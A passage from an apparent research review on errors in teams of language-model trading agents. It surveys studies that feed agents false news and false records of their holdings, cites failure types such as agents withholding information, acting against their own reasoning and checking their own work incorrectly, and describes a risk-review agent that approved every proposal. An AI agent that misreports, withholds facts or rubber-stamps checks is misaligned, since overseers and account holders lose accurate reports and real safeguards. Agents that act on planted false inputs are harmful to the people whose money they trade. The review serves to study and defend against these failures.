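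The isolated groups in the October experiment offer a little evidence on shared models. All ten agents on Opus bought TSMC, compared with five of ten on DeepSeek, two of ten on Grok and two of ten on Sol. A rule against communication between firms' agents would not have prevented the Opus purchases. A market with a mixture of these models would have had fewer buyers than one where every firm used Opus. But these figures cover one stock in one week, and the agents on all four models delegated their research to the same set of other models, which may have made their choices more alike.

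## Where do errors enter a team, and how do they spread?

An error can enter a team of trading agents at any step, from the first data request to the final order. It spreads when later agents accept it as fact, often because they have no way to check it. In the tests so far, the largest loss came from an agent with a false record of its own holdings, rather than from one that read false news. The remedies with the best evidence are fairly simple. One is to show the deciding agent what the account really holds, and the other is to enforce order limits in ordinary code.

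### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs from seven software frameworks. The tasks were coding, mathematics and general problems, not trading. From a close reading of 150 records, they identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
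| Coordination | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking incorrectly |

Some of these mainly waste computation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also points out that repeated steps, lost histories and restarted conversations can occur only among agents that share one running process. They could affect a system like TradingAgents, where one program runs every agent, but not agents that belong to separate firms and keep their own contexts.

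Other types could change what a team buys. In the running example, a team considers shares in Orrin Controls, the fictional valve maker with a large new order and a growing stock of unsold valves:

| Step | What could go wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching data | The latest accounts are missing, so the fundamentals analyst uses last year's without asking | Failing to ask for clarification |
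| Summarising | The news analyst omits that the utility can cancel its order | Withholding information |
| Deciding | The research manager never considers the unsold valves | Ignoring another agent's input |
| Reviewing risk | The risk agents approve a purchase without looking up how many Orrin shares the account already holds | Checking too little |
| Placing the order | The fund manager decides on 100 shares but orders 1,000 | Acting against one's own reasoning |

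The list covers agents' behaviour, so it has no type for a wrong price from a data supplier or an arithmetic error. Failing to notice either would count as a checking failure.

Checking errors may be the most important group. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same error types to investigations outside finance, and incorrect checks separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. They occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has almost by definition checked it incorrectly.

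### Wrong figures and unsupported claims

Suppose Orrin earned $0.625 a share last quarter, or $2.50 over the year. At $50, the shares cost 20 times annual earnings. If the fundamentals analyst divides by the quarterly figure instead, it gets a ratio of 80, which makes the shares look extremely expensive. The bull and the bear both read 80 and argue about whether Orrin's growth justifies that ratio. Neither has a reason to redo the division, just as no agent questioned the faulty relative strength index in TradingAgents' Apple run.

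The remedy is to send the ratio with the price, the earnings and the period the earnings cover. Ordinary code can then recalculate the ratio before the debate begins.

Models also cite evidence that was not in their prompts. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, looked for this in TradeArena, a test bed that records each agent's data, reasoning and orders. An automatic check scored reasoning for unsupported claims and related faults, such as citing news or earnings absent from the prompt or contradicting the latest price move. One model had high scores in 18 of 52 weekly decisions, and another in 3 of 52. The scores were only weakly related to rejected orders, so it is unclear how much harm the unsupported claims did.

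Designers could require a source and date for every claim. A date would probably have helped the agents that mistook an old attack for news in the October experiment, but it would not expose a recent article that is false. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at each hand-off, such as whether a report fills in every required field and whether companies' names stay consistent between reports. The paper matches these checks to several of Cemri and colleagues' types of failure, but does not measure how many failures they prevent.

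*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of false news over a simulated month of trading in about 100 large Nasdaq shares. An agent that could choose its own tools earned 11.6% with true news, 7.8% with no news and 5.3% with false news.

Another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order, earned 5.8% when given false news. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence partly protected it, because its holdings stayed small and varied. But they did not report a run in which this agent received true news, so the effect of false news on its return is unknown. In the normal runs of their other tests, it earned only about 1%.

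### Facts that don't reach the deciding agent

An analyst that reads 200 pages and writes one has to leave things out, and it may not know which facts the manager lacks. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiveOption*, measured the cost of leaving out one kind of information, the account's own holdings. In their system, one component analyses the market and another turns its decisions into orders for options. They tested three models on options that expire the same day, hiding one type of information at a time and comparing 24 matched sessions per model:

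| Information hidden | Trades per session | Average maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 4.4% |
| The account's holdings and cash | 16.1 | 12.4% |
| The rules of the task | 30.7 | 4.5% |
| Risk measures and prices over several time scales | 4.4 | 1.0% |

When the agents could not see their own portfolio, they traded about half as often, but their average drawdown nearly tripled, rising for all three models. The average return rose by 2.4 percentage points, but the median return fell for every model, and none of the changes in return was statistically significant. The agents in the last row hardly traded, so their low drawdown is not evidence of skill.

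In a real team, some other agent would probably have the portfolio data. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a hand-off fails completely, which is worse than a careless summary. Still, it supports giving the deciding agent the raw figures for cash, holdings and open orders instead of another agent's description of them.

This argument does not apply to every document. When Luo and colleagues hid the news from agents trading around earnings announcements, the average drawdown rose only from 7.0% to 8.0%. Sending every document to the manager would also remove the main reason for having analysts.

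### Confidence and agreement

A manager that can't check its analysts' work may follow whichever one sounds most certain. *AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026) provides some evidence that confidence is a poor guide. The system it describes trades cryptocurrencies with an analyst, a risk manager and an agent that executes orders. The analyst gives each proposal a confidence score from 0 to 1. The average score was almost the same for the largest currencies (0.757) as for those the system traded only once or twice (0.753), but 60% of the first group's trades made money, compared with 49% of the second's. The first group had only 15 trades, so luck could explain the difference in results.

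Agreement can mislead a team too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had five arrangements of agents forecast 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 without web search. These are three of the questions on which the arrangements disagreed most, and in each case the event happened:

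| Question | Market price | Forecasts that went wrong | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price in April | 59% | Debate 12%, consensus 15% | 55% to 85% |
| An actress's award nomination | 87% | Consensus 35% | 83% to 87% |
| American football bet | 50% | Pipeline 25% | 50% |

In the consensus arrangement, agents revised their forecasts until they converged. On the award question, their forecasts varied at first but settled on 35%, far from the right answer. In the pipeline, a researcher passed its work to an analyst, which then passed its own work to a forecaster. None of them had real evidence about the football game, but the analyst and the forecaster each treated the text they received as if it contained some, and the forecaster turned it into a firm forecast.

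Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the oil forecast to a correct minority giving in to the group. That is plausible, but their comparison uses only each arrangement's final forecast, so it does not show whether any debater started with the right view.

The pipeline had the best average Brier score, 0.153, and consensus had the worst, 0.181. The oil and award questions account for about 40% of that gap. None of the ten pairwise differences between arrangements was significant in a standard test, so the cases are more useful for illustrating how errors spread than for choosing an arrangement.

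These cases suggest two simple safeguards. The team can keep every agent's first forecast beside the final one, so that the deciding agent can check whether new evidence changed the group's view. It can also let any agent report that it found nothing. The experiment tested neither safeguard, although combining independent forecasts without discussion scored 0.159, somewhat better than the 0.170 for debate (lower is better).

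### False records of the account

Suppose the team sells its 100 Orrin shares, but its memory still lists them. The next day it decides to sell them again. If the account allows short selling, the second sale opens a short position of 100 shares that nobody intended.

Yan and colleagues tested how far false records could change trading, using the same two designs as in their news test. These are the returns over the simulated month:

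| False information | Free choice of tools: normal | Free choice of tools: false record | Fixed sequence: normal | Fixed sequence: false record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trades | 7.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | −0.2% |
| Current holdings | 7.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% | −61.0% |

The fixed-sequence agent, working from a false record of its holdings, kept selling shares it did not have. Its positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, and most were bets against a rising market. The other agent earned more than usual, but only by taking more risk. Its largest holding reached 63% of the account instead of 39%.

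These results each cover a single month and exclude trading costs, and the smaller differences could be chance, though not the 61% loss. The fixed sequence of steps gave no protection because every step relied on the same false record. A risk agent that read the same record would not have helped either.

Such mistakes can also arise indirectly. In a test with corrupted prices, an agent sold all its Apple shares, then reasoned the next day as if it still owned nine.

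The obvious remedy is to compare the team's record with the broker's before each order and stop if they differ. Yan and colleagues call for such checks but do not test them. Position limits also need to use the broker's figures, because under a limit based on the false record, each sale would have appeared to reduce risk when it was increasing the short position.

### Do agents heed risk reports?

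A risk agent is useful only if its warnings change what the others do. Xue tested this with five models that each made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Ordinary code cut any position that broke a limit. In one version, the model then received a true report of the cuts and failed orders. In another, the report had the same layout but made-up figures, and in a third there was no report. The table gives the total size of the positions each model proposed late in the test, as a share of the account:

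| Model | True report | Made-up report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 89% | 101% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 107% | 102% | 102% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 110% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 109% | 117% |
| Average | 91% | 99% | 105% |

True reports made four of the five models more cautious, and Gemini much more so. But made-up reports had, on average, over 40% of that effect, so the models seem to have reacted partly to the mere presence of a warning.

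The effect on returns is much less certain. Returns were better with true reports than with no reports for three models and worse for two, and every version lost money. Xue gives two results for Gemini with true reports, a loss of 30.8% in one comparison and 19.9% in another. A gap that large between two runs under the same conditions could hide any benefit from the reports. The proposed positions varied less, at 61% and 64%.

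After the code cut a proposal, the models proposed smaller positions the following week in 49% to 75% of cases. A cut tends to follow an unusually large proposal, so the next one would often be smaller even if the models had learned nothing. Even without reports, the models' proposals shrank over the year. With true reports, the code still had to intervene again the following week in 61% to 85% of cases.

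Xue then gave three models a false report of severe problems. Gemini's proposed positions fell from 64% to 51% of the account and Claude's from 99% to 89%. GPT-5.5's fell from 94% to 90%, a change no larger than the difference between its two runs with true reports. A risk agent that reports a nonexistent problem could therefore affect trades as much as one that finds a real problem. Code generated the reports in these tests, so the models might respond differently to another agent's arguments.

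### Fixed limits and order checks

A limit enforced in ordinary code applies whatever a model proposes. In a test with 51 American shares, GPT-5.5 proposed putting a combined 160% of the account into Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose prices move almost identically. It justified each position by that class's recent price rise, as if the two were separate opportunities. TradeArena's limits cut the combined position to 9.5% of the account.

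Limits reliably reduce the size of a mistake, but they don't reliably improve results. Xue ran two unnamed models with and without limits over the same 52 weeks:

| | Return with limits | Return without limits | Maximum drawdown with limits | Maximum drawdown without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −30.6% | −16.6% | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Model B | −10.3% | −8.9% | 27.7% | 31.7% |

The limits made the drawdowns slightly smaller and the losses larger. Xue also tested a strategy without a language model on the same three assets in four overlapping two-year periods. The limits reduced its drawdown in two periods and increased it in the other two. The limits are therefore better treated as protection against extreme positions, like the one that lost Yan and colleagues' agent 61%, than as a source of profit.

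An order can also stay within every limit and still contradict the team's plan. In another of Luo and colleagues' tests, agents had to hold a set number of shares and buy options to protect them against a fall in price. For four companies, the agent running on Llama 3.3 held fewer shares than required on 58 to 246 of the year's 250 trading days, and at times held none. The system checked that each order was valid and affordable, but not that the agent held the shares the options were meant to protect.

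An independent check can catch this only if the decision is in a fixed form that states the share, direction, quantity and purpose. Code can then compare the decision with the order and the account. In Orrin's case, the check would block an order for 1,000 shares when the approved number was 100. Luo and colleagues argue that such checks outside the model are essential, but they did not run their system without its checks to measure the benefit.

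AgenticAITA shows that a team's apparent caution can come from fixed rules and from the first agent alone. Over five days in April 2026, market moves triggered 157 runs, which used live prices and simulated orders. The analyst, the first agent, chose to wait in 13 of them (8.3%). Fixed rules blocked another five (3.2%), for reasons such as low stated confidence or a position above $500. Letteri calls the combined 11.5% "agentic friction" and argues that it confirms that the agents really negotiated and produced outcomes that a single agent would not have.

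The counts don't support that claim. A single agent can also decide to wait, and code can apply the same rules to its orders. Only the risk manager's own review, which came after the fixed rules, required a second language model. That review received 139 proposals, and the system executed all of them. If the true rejection rate were above about 2%, 139 approvals in a row would be unlikely.

The risk manager could also change the size of a trade, so it may have had influence that the counts don't include. But it did not correct the system's most obvious fault, which was that 142 of the analyst's 144 proposed trades were bets on rising prices, in a week when Bitcoin fell by about 15%. The fixed rules could not catch this because they were applied to one trade at a time. Letteri plans to add a sceptical agent that argues against each proposal. A cap on the account's total exposure in one direction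 would be simpler, and comparing the two would test whether the job needs another agent.
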